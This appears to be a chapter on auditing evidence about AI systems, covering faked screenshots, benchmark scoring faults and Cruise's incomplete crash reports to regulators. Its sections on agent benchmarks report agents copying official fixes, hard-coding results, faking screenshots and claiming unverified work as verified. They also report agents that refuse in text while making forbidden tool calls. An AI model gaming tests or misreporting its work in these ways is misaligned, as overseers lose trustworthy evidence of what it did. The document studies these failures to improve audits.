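The formula only works if the auditor knows about every trial. If two hundred answers drawn at random from the log were all clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.5%. But sales staff could also get two hundred clean screenshots from a chatbot that fails 70% of the time by making about 670 attempts and discarding the rest. The two sets could look identical in screenshots. The trials also have to come from one release and resemble what customers ask.

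### Fake screenshots that people believed

Google rolled out AI Overviews, which puts an AI-written summary above its search results, in the United States on 14 May 2024. Users soon posted screenshots of its worst answers. Quartz reported that the feature had suggested adding glue to pizza, eating one rock a day and, to a depressed user, jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge.

The answers about glue and rocks were real. But Google said in its 30 May statement, *AI Overviews*, that the dangerous answers about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars never appeared, and that people had shared a large number of faked screenshots.

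The New York Times used one fabricated answer as an example in an article and then issued a correction. In a note preserved in the Birdwatch Archive (2024), a user of X explained that the person who posted the image had made it with the browser's Inspect Element function, a web developers' tool that lets anyone rewrite a page's text on their own screen. The note is anonymous, but Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* also mentions the correction and an apparently faked screenshot behind it.

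Google's denial did not put an end to the bridge story. Android Authority repeated it as fact in its article about the denial.

An auditor has to know which of the failures shown in screenshots happened, because they have different causes. Google traced its AI search's advice to eat rocks to a satirical article and its advice about glue to a forum. Telling a depressed person to jump off a bridge would point to a failure of the safeguards on health questions, which is a more serious finding. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* argued that the fake screenshots were almost beside the point, because a search engine that recommends eating rocks makes nearly any screenshot plausible. That is a fair comment on Google's reputation, but it's less help to an auditor.

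Google's denial also comes from an interested party, and the company published no logs with it. Google advised people who saw these screenshots to run the search themselves. That was a weak test by then, because the company had already made more than a dozen technical changes, including extra limits on health answers. Companies also have a strong motive to fix whatever people have captured in screenshots. Willison, in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, mentions hearing that AI developers use the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose biggest risk is one embarrassing image.

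Google also reported finding violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Even if that rate is correct, it allows up to about 140 violations per billion such queries, which would be enough to supply a week of viral screenshots.

In early 2026, screenshots spread from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users). The screenshots appeared to show agents discussing how to communicate in private. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that investigates AI risks, looked into the three most viral. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes his findings that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that doesn't exist. Somebody may have forged the third image, or the post may have since disappeared.

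Even a screenshot that matched a live Moltbook post would have been poor evidence that an AI wrote it. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found a way to pose as any agent on the site and edit any post. Nagli added that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

AI agents can also fake screenshots when a task requires them as proof. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 computer tasks, with instructions not to fabricate evidence. An AI judge checked the agents' action logs as well as their finished work for nine kinds of shortcut, including fake screenshots. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 53.5% before this check and 33.3% after it. Fake screenshots may account for only a small part of the drop, since the other shortcuts included hard-coded results and imitation services. Still, a company that has an agent collect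 its audit evidence should keep the agent's action log along with the screenshots.

### Can people or software spot a fake?

People are bad at telling fake screenshots from real ones when they have only the image. For *SynCred-Bench* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues generated 600 fake chat windows, dashboards, notices, receipts and similar images, and collected 450 real ones. Twenty university students judged a sample of 200, with five votes on each image. The majority vote caught 63% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 27% of the real images. The best commercial detector, Hive AI, caught 75.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the real images.

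The false alarms matter a lot when fakes are rare. If an audit file held 1,000 screenshots and 50 were fake, a panel with the students' error rates would flag about 288 images, but only about 32 of those would be fake. At its error rates in the test, Hive would flag about 46 images, 38 of them correctly, and miss 12 fakes. The detector is therefore useful for deciding which images to check first, but an image that passes may still be fake. All the fakes in this test came from one image generator, GPT Image 2, so the detector might do better or worse on fakes from other generators.

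General-purpose AI models did much worse. Fifteen of them caught an average of 10.5% of the fakes when Yang and colleagues limited false alarms to 5%. Their explanations for accepting a fake often cited its tidy layout or the familiar look of the interface, which are what a forger copies. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detection methods on 20,000 text-heavy images, about 80% of them screen images, and no method reached 80% accuracy. GPT-5.4 caught 37.8% of the fakes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 50.9%. Both models are now some way behind the best, and newer ones may do better.

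A small edit to a genuine image, such as one changed number on a dashboard, may be a greater risk to an auditor. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on documents that had never been on paper and whose text had been altered with AI tools. None got more than 51.1% of these images right, when guessing would get 50%. The paper leaves screenshots to future work, but they have never been on paper either, so there is little reason to expect better results.

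These detectors look for traces of AI generation. A forgery made with Inspect Element may contain none, because the browser displays the edited text just as it would the original.

Suspicion can also lead people to reject real evidence. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 lay people to tell real evidence photographs from AI-made ones. They were right 64.8% of the time, but they judged 51.3% of the real receipts and lists to be fake. Looking for longer didn't seem to help. Accuracy was 72% for the fastest fifth of answers and about 61% for the slowest, probably because hard images take longer.

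In one very small experiment, checking a document's details against each other worked better than studying its appearance. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave three experienced reviewers packages of bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms in which an AI agent had changed the applicant's identity. The reviewers didn't know that every file was a forgery. Of their 132 judgements, only 14 (10.6%) included a concern about something the agent had changed, and all 14 came from mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Some reviewers also complained that transactions looked cropped or backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements looked that way too.

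The study used three reviewers and no genuine files, so its 10.6% figure can't represent the whole profession. The lead author and some colleagues also work for a company that sells fraud detection. The reviewers found nothing in the 31 files where the identifiers all agreed. A careful forger would make them agree, so the auditor needs to compare the file with something the forger doesn't control.

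### What makes a screenshot usable

A screenshot is often a good lead. The Proof News journalist collected bad AI Overviews from users of a social network, then tested them to avoid fakes. An auditor can treat a customer's screenshot the same way, by searching the logs for the exchange and asking the live chatbot the same question. Failing to reproduce the answer doesn't clear the company, for the same reasons that Google's advice was a weak test.

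Screenshots are also useful as illustrations. Once the auditor has used logs to establish how often the chatbot refuses, a screenshot in the audit report can show readers what a refusal looks like. For some claims about an interface, a screenshot is better evidence than a log. If the company claims that every answer carries a visible warning, the log may confirm that the software sent the warning, but only an image of the screen shows whether it was too faint to notice or cut off by the edge of the window. If the auditor knows where the image came from, it proves that the interface looked that way at least once.

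To check a claim about how a system behaves or what happened over a period, the auditor first needs the query behind the screenshot. For a chatbot, this is the whole conversation, and for a dashboard, it is the filters and date range. A dashboard can show "Unsafe answers: 0" for almost any system if the filter covers only the last ten minutes. The screenshot should also show the full window, including the time, web address and account name. A forger can alter all of these too, but the auditor can check them against other records.

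Ideally, the auditor takes the screenshot, or watches over a shared screen while an employee logs in, opens the page and reloads it. Reloading fetches the page again, which removes simple edits made with the browser's Inspect Element tool. These steps rule out the easiest forgeries, but not a page that the company built for the audit.

The auditor should then ask for an export from the same system, such as a file of conversations with their identifiers and times, and find the entry that matches the screenshot. If the pharmacy company's warfarin refusal is in the export, the auditor can read the messages before it and look for other attempts at the same question. If the export covers that day but has no matching entry, either the image is false or the export is incomplete, and the company has to explain which.

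## What can a summary of test results hide?

An auditor with an export of conversations can read what happened, but most people who judge an AI system see only a score calculated from such records. Even if the score is calculated correctly, its label can be misleading about what it measures.

Suppose the pharmacy company's chatbot really did decline 98% of 1,000 dosing requests and gave out a dose in the other 20. If 40 of the requests were about children, and 16 of the 20 failures were among those, the chatbot declined only 60% of the requests about children and 99.6% of the rest. The auditor can't work this out from the overall 98%, and needs the result of each request and a note of whom it was about.

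### Missing runs and changed denominators

Some test runs end without a pass or a fail, for example because the software crashes or the model returns nothing. Somebody then has to decide whether to count the run as a failure or leave it out of the total. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined how 50 popular software repositories for training and testing AI agents handle such runs. None of the repositories reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score.

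The way a summary counts missing answers can change a comparison even when the underlying records are the same. Two published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, used the same version of GPT-4o in different harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless. SWE-agent submitted no answer to 50 of the problems and Agentless to 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if a missing answer counts as a failure, but by 13.3 points if only submitted answers count. The larger figure is more useful to someone who needs every problem solved, but either is acceptable if the report states the rule.

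Changing the definition of success can have a much larger effect. In MLE-Bench, agents enter past machine-learning contests. Masters and colleagues found that 34.2% of one set of archived entries passed if passing meant beating the median entry, but 13.3% did if it meant winning a gold medal. On τ-bench, a customer service test, a change of grading rule moved scores by 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores on two simpler tests, made up of short coding and science questions, shifted by a point or less. Masters and colleagues could only rescore tests that had public records and rival scoring rules, so their figures don't show how large the effect usually is.

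### A radiology benchmark that did not run as described

A more serious problem is that the test itself can differ from its description. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, found this in his own pilot study of how well AI models write reports on chest X-rays. The plan was to give 30 X-ray studies to five families of models with two prompts, called System A and System B, for a total of 300 calls.

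Kozłowski found discrepancies while preparing the study for submission and then audited the project as it stood on 27 July 2026. He examined the code, image files, outputs, statistics and published copies without calling any model again. The audit separates six states of a result because evidence about one may prove nothing about the next.

| State | What the auditor asks | What the audit found |
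|---|---|---|
| Intended | What was the study meant to compare, and on which cases? | The plan called for two prompts and frontal X-rays from an official test set |
| Executed | Which prompt, image and model did each call use? | Both sets of Claude calls used a third prompt |
| Observed | What output did the project keep? | Two files were empty but logged as successes, and one was missing |
| Analysed | Which cases and labels entered the statistics? | The analysis compared results from different cases as if they matched |
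| Reported | What did the manuscript claim? | Headline figures and model names changed from one correction to the next |
| Released | What could a reader download? | The public files still contained old tables, figures and names |

The prompt error came from a common feature of the programming language Python. The part of the program that called Claude copied a default prompt, System C, when it started. The main program later replaced the original prompt with A or B, but this did not change the copy. All 60 Claude calls, 30 labelled A and 30 labelled B, therefore used C. The file names, progress messages and columns of results all had the intended labels, so the data looked like a balanced experiment. Any difference between the two Claude columns is only variation between runs of the same prompt. Kozłowski had not kept the requests and inferred the error from the code, which could not have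 behaved otherwise.

The models also received four of the 30 studies with light and dark swapped. Some X-ray files store brightness in reverse, and the project's software failed to invert these four before display. The same four files didn't record the angle of the X-ray, and a fifth showed a side view, so only 25 studies met the requirement for frontal images. The 30 studies came from 28 patients, not 30.

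Of the 300 planned calls, 297 produced a usable report. An earlier count of 299 was based on the log, which recorded "ok" for the two empty files. A log entry is normally an underlying record, but here the "ok" was the program's own assessment of the result, and file size was better evidence.

Another AI model then turned each report into labels for 14 findings, such as whether a disease was present. Nobody had checked its labels against a human reader's, and it received only the first 4,000 characters of five of the reports. The reference answers also came from automated labelling, applied to the radiologists' original reports. The score therefore measured how well two automated readings agreed. A low score could mean that the AI report was wrong, that the radiologist had left something out or that the labelling model had misread a sentence.

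The results depended on how the project counted these labels. One of the 14 was "No Finding", which means the opposite of the other 13, but the analysis pooled them all. Removing it changed which prompt did better for one model family, and counting "uncertain" as a positive finding did the same for another.

### Why recalculation could not save the result

The study's main statistic was Cochran's Q, which compares how much success rates differ between several conditions tried on the same cases with how much they would differ by chance. The study had ten conditions (five model families with two prompts each) and 30 × 14 = 420 combinations of case and finding.

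Cochran's Q requires each row to contain results for the same case and finding. The original analysis deleted missing results from each condition separately, then cut all ten lists to the length of the shortest, 383 entries. If one list had lost its second entry, its third result moved up and was compared with the second result in the other lists. The mistake caused no error message because all ten lists had the same length.

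When Kozłowski matched the results by case and finding instead, 369 combinations were complete in all ten conditions, and Q rose from 154.73 to 182.29. Of the 45 possible pairs of conditions, the number that differed significantly after correction for multiple testing rose from 18 to 20.

The corrected Q is higher, but that doesn't make it stronger evidence that the conditions differed. Two of the ten columns still had the wrong prompt, four images were still reversed and the labels were still unchecked. Recalculating could not supply the right inputs, because nobody had ever run Claude with prompts A and B. The corrected figure also has no reliable p-value, because the calculation treats 14 findings from one X-ray as if they were independent.

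Kozłowski withdrew these claims:

- that System B reduces hallucinations;
- the ranking of the five model families;
- the comparison of Claude's behaviour under the two prompts;
- that a model's size, or whether it is open or proprietary, explains its performance;
- that the published files reproduce the paper.

He kept the recalculated statistics only as a description of the archived labels. He decided not to publish a new ranking based on the undamaged data, because he would have chosen which data to keep after seeing the defects.

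Old results can stay in circulation after their author corrects them. Kozłowski uploaded the study's files to Zenodo, a public research archive, on 18 July 2026. When he later corrected the manuscript, the old model names and results remained in the archive and in parallel versions prepared for journals. A reader who downloaded the files would have found tables that agreed with each other but described a version of the study that Kozłowski no longer supported.

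The audit's rules of evidence would apply to most tests of AI systems:

| What the auditor wants to establish | Poor proxy | Preferred evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompt the model received | The condition's name, or a prompt in the source code | The text of the request, or code traced all the way to it | Make no claim about the prompt's effect |
| Which image it received | The file name | The image's technical data, the conversion steps and the final image | Exclude the image |
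| Which model answered | A family name or an alias | The identifier requested and the one the provider returned, with the time | Limit any claim about a particular model |
| Whether the call succeeded | An "ok" in the log | A record with content, a request number and a final status | Count empty, missing, blocked and cut-off outputs separately |
| Whether compared results match | Lists of equal length | Case and finding identifiers, with a stated rule for missing data | Reject the comparison |
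| What readers received | The author's corrected working copy | The files in the dated public archive | Treat the correction as unpublished |

Missing evidence is different from evidence of a mismatch. If the provider never returned a model identifier, the auditor can't confirm which model answered, but has no reason to conclude it was the wrong one. The two identical Claude prompts do prove that the intended comparison never took place.

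One small project can't show how common such faults are. Kozłowski also designed the project, audited it himself and decided which claims survived. No one has repeated the audit, and patient confidentiality prevents him from publishing the case-level data an outsider would need to do so. He withdrew nearly every result, though, which makes leniency, the usual worry about a self-audit, less of a concern. Some of the faults would have been easy to catch. For example, comparing the text of one A request and one B request for each model would have exposed the prompt error before the 60 calls.

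### Passes that the agents had not earned

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, but its score usually depends only on the outcome. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000, and published the logs. They used AI tools to search 1,634 of the transcripts for particular behaviours and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases, an agent that was supposed to research a question on the web had found the benchmark's answers there. Other agents wrote plausible results into their code to pass a test. One harness for an airline customer service test included questions from the test among its worked examples, so the researchers discarded its results.

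More recent studies have counted how often this happens. For *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had AI judges read 3,810 transcripts of successful runs on five benchmarks. They recorded a violation only if the transcript showed how the agent got round the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected, or was meant to affect, its grade.

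The highest rates came from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair real software projects. The test environment often included the project's later history, and agents looked up the official repair there and copied it.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
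| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

The denominator changes in this table too, because an agent that stops copying may fail the task and so drop out of the passes. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 still had violations on 24, so most of the improvement remains. The cause of the improvement is less certain, because Luo and colleagues did not standardise access to the internet or to project history, and the newer models may have had fewer chances to cheat.

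*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, where agents are supposed to work out answers to research problems, agents benefited from a shortcut in 331 of 494 successful runs (67%), usually by finding the paper behind the question and copying its solution. Answers that closely matched the source scored 0.85 on average, and the others 0.40. Shortcuts were much rarer on most other benchmarks, and five groups of runs had none. On one benchmark, a grader error gave an empty submission full marks without any cheating by the agent.

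Blocking one route to a test's answers can leave another open. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-Bench Pro task in which an early repair blocked access to the project's history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The repair looked successful because the original trick no longer worked, but then one of seven new attempts found the copy.

Developers have started to check their own test results for cheating. The AI company Poolside says in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that it removed leaked project history from its copies of the benchmarks. It then had an AI judge look for known forms of cheating in all of its models' runs, reviewed the results by hand and found no significant cheating. This is more informative than a score alone, but it is still a summary. An auditor would want the judge's verdicts and the transcripts, to see what the company considered insignificant.

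### Faulty tasks and graders that did not run

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues studied 13 models on τ-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline policy the agent was told to follow, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

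Kirgis and colleagues scored models by the share of tasks they could complete five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. This means models reliably completed an average of 10.4 tasks, only 0.4 of them from the faulty half. However, the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, so it was better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. The 40.0% figure may therefore need further correction.

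On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the fault was in the grading software. The leaderboard used the airline test to compare Tool-Calling, a harness written for this benchmark, with Generalist, a general-purpose harness. Generalist scored 13 points lower across nine models and 41 tasks that involved the booking database, which made it look as if a general-purpose agent was much less accurate.

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated the scores from the published logs. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and Generalist often stopped after a closing message that didn't count as an ending. The grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap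 disappeared.

Part of this increase is less impressive than it looks, because in many of the tasks the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. It is fair to apply the lenient rule to both harnesses, since it had already applied to Tool-Calling's runs. But the tie shows only that the two harnesses score alike on this test, not that they serve customers equally well.

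Liu found other errors in the same leaderboard. Its cost column counted some model calls twice, so the reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had really cost $74.99, and both prices are plausible. The stored records also contained errors. To check an answer, the grader carried out the correct actions itself, and the software saved them in the list of the agent's actions. This affected 68% of 2,334 records, and in 58 of them the agent had done nothing but appeared to have completed the full correct sequence. Anyone who treated these lists as underlying records would have credited the agents with the grader's work.

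Even regrading old results can introduce errors. Liu regraded four saved files with newer software for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software had misidentified the type of test and left out tools that the original runs had used. It issued warnings but still produced scores.

The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the three errors in their data within five weeks and added notices to the website. They left the old numbers in place, and anyone who had already copied them into a report would still have the uncorrected version. Liu also had to correct his own audit, whose first version had counted 73 graded runs as ungraded. These errors came from only two leaderboards, so it is unknown how often others have similar ones. Liu expects there are more because the causes are ordinary, and he recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader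 scored. A label such as "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have shown readers that almost half the runs were ungraded.

### Equal scores, different risks

Two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways. On the web tests in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an agent that declined to answer and one that leaked a customer's credit card details would both have scored zero. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong card, which counted the same as any other failure in the accuracy figure.

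Kirgis and colleagues examined the 13 valid airline tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same benchmark score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that chose between them on the score alone would have missed the difference most likely to cost it money. Both models are old, so the comparison is useful as a warning about scores but not for deciding which model to buy.

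Auditors need a definite question when they read transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends settling it first, for instance whether the evaluation worked as intended. The question also determines which errors matter. An auditor looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, can check every suspected case by hand and should worry mainly about cases the search misses. An auditor estimating a rate also needs to know how often the search raises false alarms.

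### Can an AI's account of its own work be trusted?

Agents usually finish a task with a short message about what they did, and people often read only that. Luo and colleagues describe a test in which an agent had to look up a work of art on a web page. The page returned only an introductory sentence, but the agent identified the work as number 17 on the page's list, gave a gallery number and said, "I've got everything verified now." The grader passed it. The judges classed the pass as unearned but not as a violation, because nothing showed that the false claim was aimed at the grader. An auditor who relied on the message would be misled whatever the agent's motive.

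A refusal rate can also hide what an agent did while refusing. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the published results of GAP, a safety test for agents that can use tools. In 4,855 cases, the written reply was safe. In 1,002 of those (20.6%), the agent had also made a forbidden tool call, and 997 of the 1,002 replies contained a visible refusal. A comparable failure would be the pharmacy's chatbot telling a customer that it couldn't open another patient's file, but opening it anyway. A refusal rate based on written replies would count all 997 as successes. The test is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so 20.6% is not an estimate for ordinary use, but it is far too high for an auditor to accept a refusal as proof that the agent made no forbidden tool call.

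*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking each recorded pass against the saved transcript, the grading code and repeated runs. The check is designed to catch, among other faults, a pass that the agent earned but reported falsely. An ordinary grader would miss this because the result is right.

A different model can read the transcript instead, as in most of the studies above. Shao and colleagues compared their AI judge with human labels on 53 Frontier Science transcripts. The judge found 29 of the 38 cases in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had done the work itself. Its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 94%, and its recall (the share of real cases it found) was 76%.

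As with the fake screenshots, false alarms matter more when real cases are rare. If only 50 of 1,000 transcripts contained copying, the same error rates would mean that only about 19% of the flagged transcripts contained it. Twelve honest cases are too few to measure the false alarm rate well, and the rate can't be as high as 2 in 12 everywhere, since the judge flagged none of 300 runs on one of the developers' internal coding tests. An auditor still has to check the judge on the system being audited.

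Luo and colleagues' AI judges did better. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same verdict as the researchers on all 31. But transcripts that two people agree on are probably easier to judge.

One objection to using an AI to read transcripts is that someone must then evaluate that AI too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, and that even imperfect reading reveals things a score can't. This is a good argument for using AI to find passages that a person then checks. It is weaker support for accepting a free-form AI summary of a log, because deciding what to mention is a broader task than looking for one behaviour. None of the error rates above applies directly to such summaries. An auditor who receives one should ask which records the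 model read, whether it read them to the end and which passages support each statement.

### Grading an audit by its weakest element

An AI reader is also less useful if it shares the weaknesses of the system it is checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading the independence of an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. They use "substrate" to mean the components a system depends on, such as its model, tools, filters and hosting.

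| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Different model versions, but some of the same tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
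| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes would show |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component | Records from a protected environment that proves which software produced them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores, because anyone who wants an undeserved good report only has to exploit one weakness. For example, a regulator's auditor would score 3 for control, but the audit would get 0 overall if that auditor used the same model as the audited agent and relied on the agent's own account. If a company won't disclose which models and tools are involved, the score on the second scale can't be higher than 1. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the opinion.

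Adding more AI auditors doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. If n auditors' errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors would provide more information than two independent ones. The study tested judges of AI-written text, so the figure may not apply to audits.

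Ghanem and Al-Bander also model an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They assume that the second agent will miss 90% of the faults the first one missed, for the same reason, and so will catch about 9.9% of them. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it catches. The audit therefore reveals 5.9% (0.099 × 0.6) of the missed faults of kinds that leave a trace in those logs, and none of the rest. The 5.9% is calculated from these assumptions, not measured, and other values they consider give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

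One objection to the lowest-grade rule is that a 2 on one scale may not be worth as much as a 2 on another. In the model, an internal team with a completely different substrate and the best evidence gets an overall grade of 1 but reveals 51.6% of missed faults in the worst case, while an audit with a 2 on every scale reveals only 45.8%. Averaging the grades would be worse. Across all 64 possible combinations, the average overstates the protection in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the minimum. It makes sense to publish all three grades, as the proposal requires, and to treat the minimum as a warning about where to look.

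A high evidence grade also doesn't mean that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked thousands of web addresses and excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. A signature on such a partial copy would still be valid. They therefore want every important record to state whether the software finished reading, which set of cases the record came from and what was left out. In Kozłowski's project, five sets of labels would have carried a note that the model had seen only the first 4,000 characters of the report.

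## What happened when a company's account was accepted without the records?

The researchers who found those faults in test results had logs or transcripts to work from. Regulators, customers and job applicants often have only what a company tells them, at least at first. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, left the worst part of a crash out of its account to regulators. HireVue, which sells hiring software, described a narrow audit as if it covered more. A third company, Delve, faces the more serious allegation that the evidence itself was made up.

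### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

At 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

Early news reports blamed Cruise and didn't mention the Nissan, so Cruise tried to correct them. It told reporters that its car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, and showed them a 21-second video that ended before the car moved again, dragging her. The staff who drafted that statement soon after midnight did not know about the dragging. By 3.45 am an engineer had worked it out from the car's data and posted it in a channel with 77 colleagues. At 6.28 am staff received a link to a 45-second recording from nine cameras that showed the whole event, and senior leaders discussed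 the dragging at 6.45 am. But Cruise kept giving reporters the old statement and the short video into the afternoon.

Most of these details come from an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024). Cruise's staff also briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its driverless permits. The staff planned to play the 45-second video without explaining it and to answer any questions.

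Notes from the meeting where staff prepared for NHTSA describe the dragging as the "biggest issue", but nobody mentioned it to the regulator. The engineer who played the video had a poor internet connection at home, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. He paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it.

| Audience | What Cruise told them on 3 October | What they saw that day | When they got the full video |
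|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Nothing about the dragging | A video that kept cutting out | 3 October, 1.40 pm |
| DMV | Nothing about the dragging | Disputed | 13 October |
| CPUC | Nothing about the dragging | No video; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered one | 19 October |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | Confirmed the movement when asked | The full video, several times | Watched it on 3 October |
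| Reporters | The car stopped immediately | A short video without the dragging | Cruise never showed it to them |

The meeting with the city officials is the closest thing to a control group, because the video played properly. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and two Cruise employees watching the video for the first time also noticed the car move off. But people with access to the recording could still miss what it showed. Cruise's head of global government affairs had watched it that morning with an adviser to the mayor and noticed the car move, but not the dragging. The company's chief legal officer told Quinn Emanuel that during the DMV briefing he had mostly watched the officials' reactions instead of the screen.

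The written reports were worse, because a faulty connection can't explain what they left out. NHTSA requires a report within a day of such a crash, with a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's first report, filed at 2.37 pm on 3 October, left out everything after the collision. The paralegal who drafted it didn't know about the dragging. Cruise's rules required the draft to be approved by a deputy general counsel who, according to the notes, had identified the dragging as the biggest issue that morning.

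A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, in particular about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates of any kind and reported to NHTSA that nothing had changed. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that a lawyer read this report before Cruise filed it. Cruise first included the dragging in a report on 3 November, after General Motors, its majority owner, pressed it to do so.

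Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, used the car's data to explain why it moved. It found that the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg just before the impact. The software therefore recorded a side collision, and it was programmed to respond to those by pulling out of traffic instead of staying put. The car first stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then reached 7.7 mph. Cruise's statement that the car had stopped immediately was therefore true only for that instant. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not guarantee that the data were complete.

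### How regulators found out, and what Cruise admitted

NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested from Cruise. The video arrived about an hour before the first written report, so NHTSA had both the record and the conflicting account that afternoon. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. The public learned of it on 6 October from Forbes, which quoted a local politician. Cruise had decided not to answer the magazine's questions.

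What the DMV saw on 3 October is still unclear. Its officials maintained that the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who could remember thought they had played the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's security staff examined the engineer's computer but could not settle the matter. Ten days later, Cruise showed the DMV a longer video from six cameras, which lacked the low front views that best showed the impact. An official reportedly objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. That suggests the officials had seen at least part of the full recording. If the picture froze at the first stop, that would explain both sides' memories. If Cruise had handed over a copy at the meeting, nobody would have had to rely on memory.

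The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the omission. Cruise's leaders insisted that they had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel considered this irrelevant because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent the video to NHTSA within hours and shown it to city officials, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the video from the DMV.

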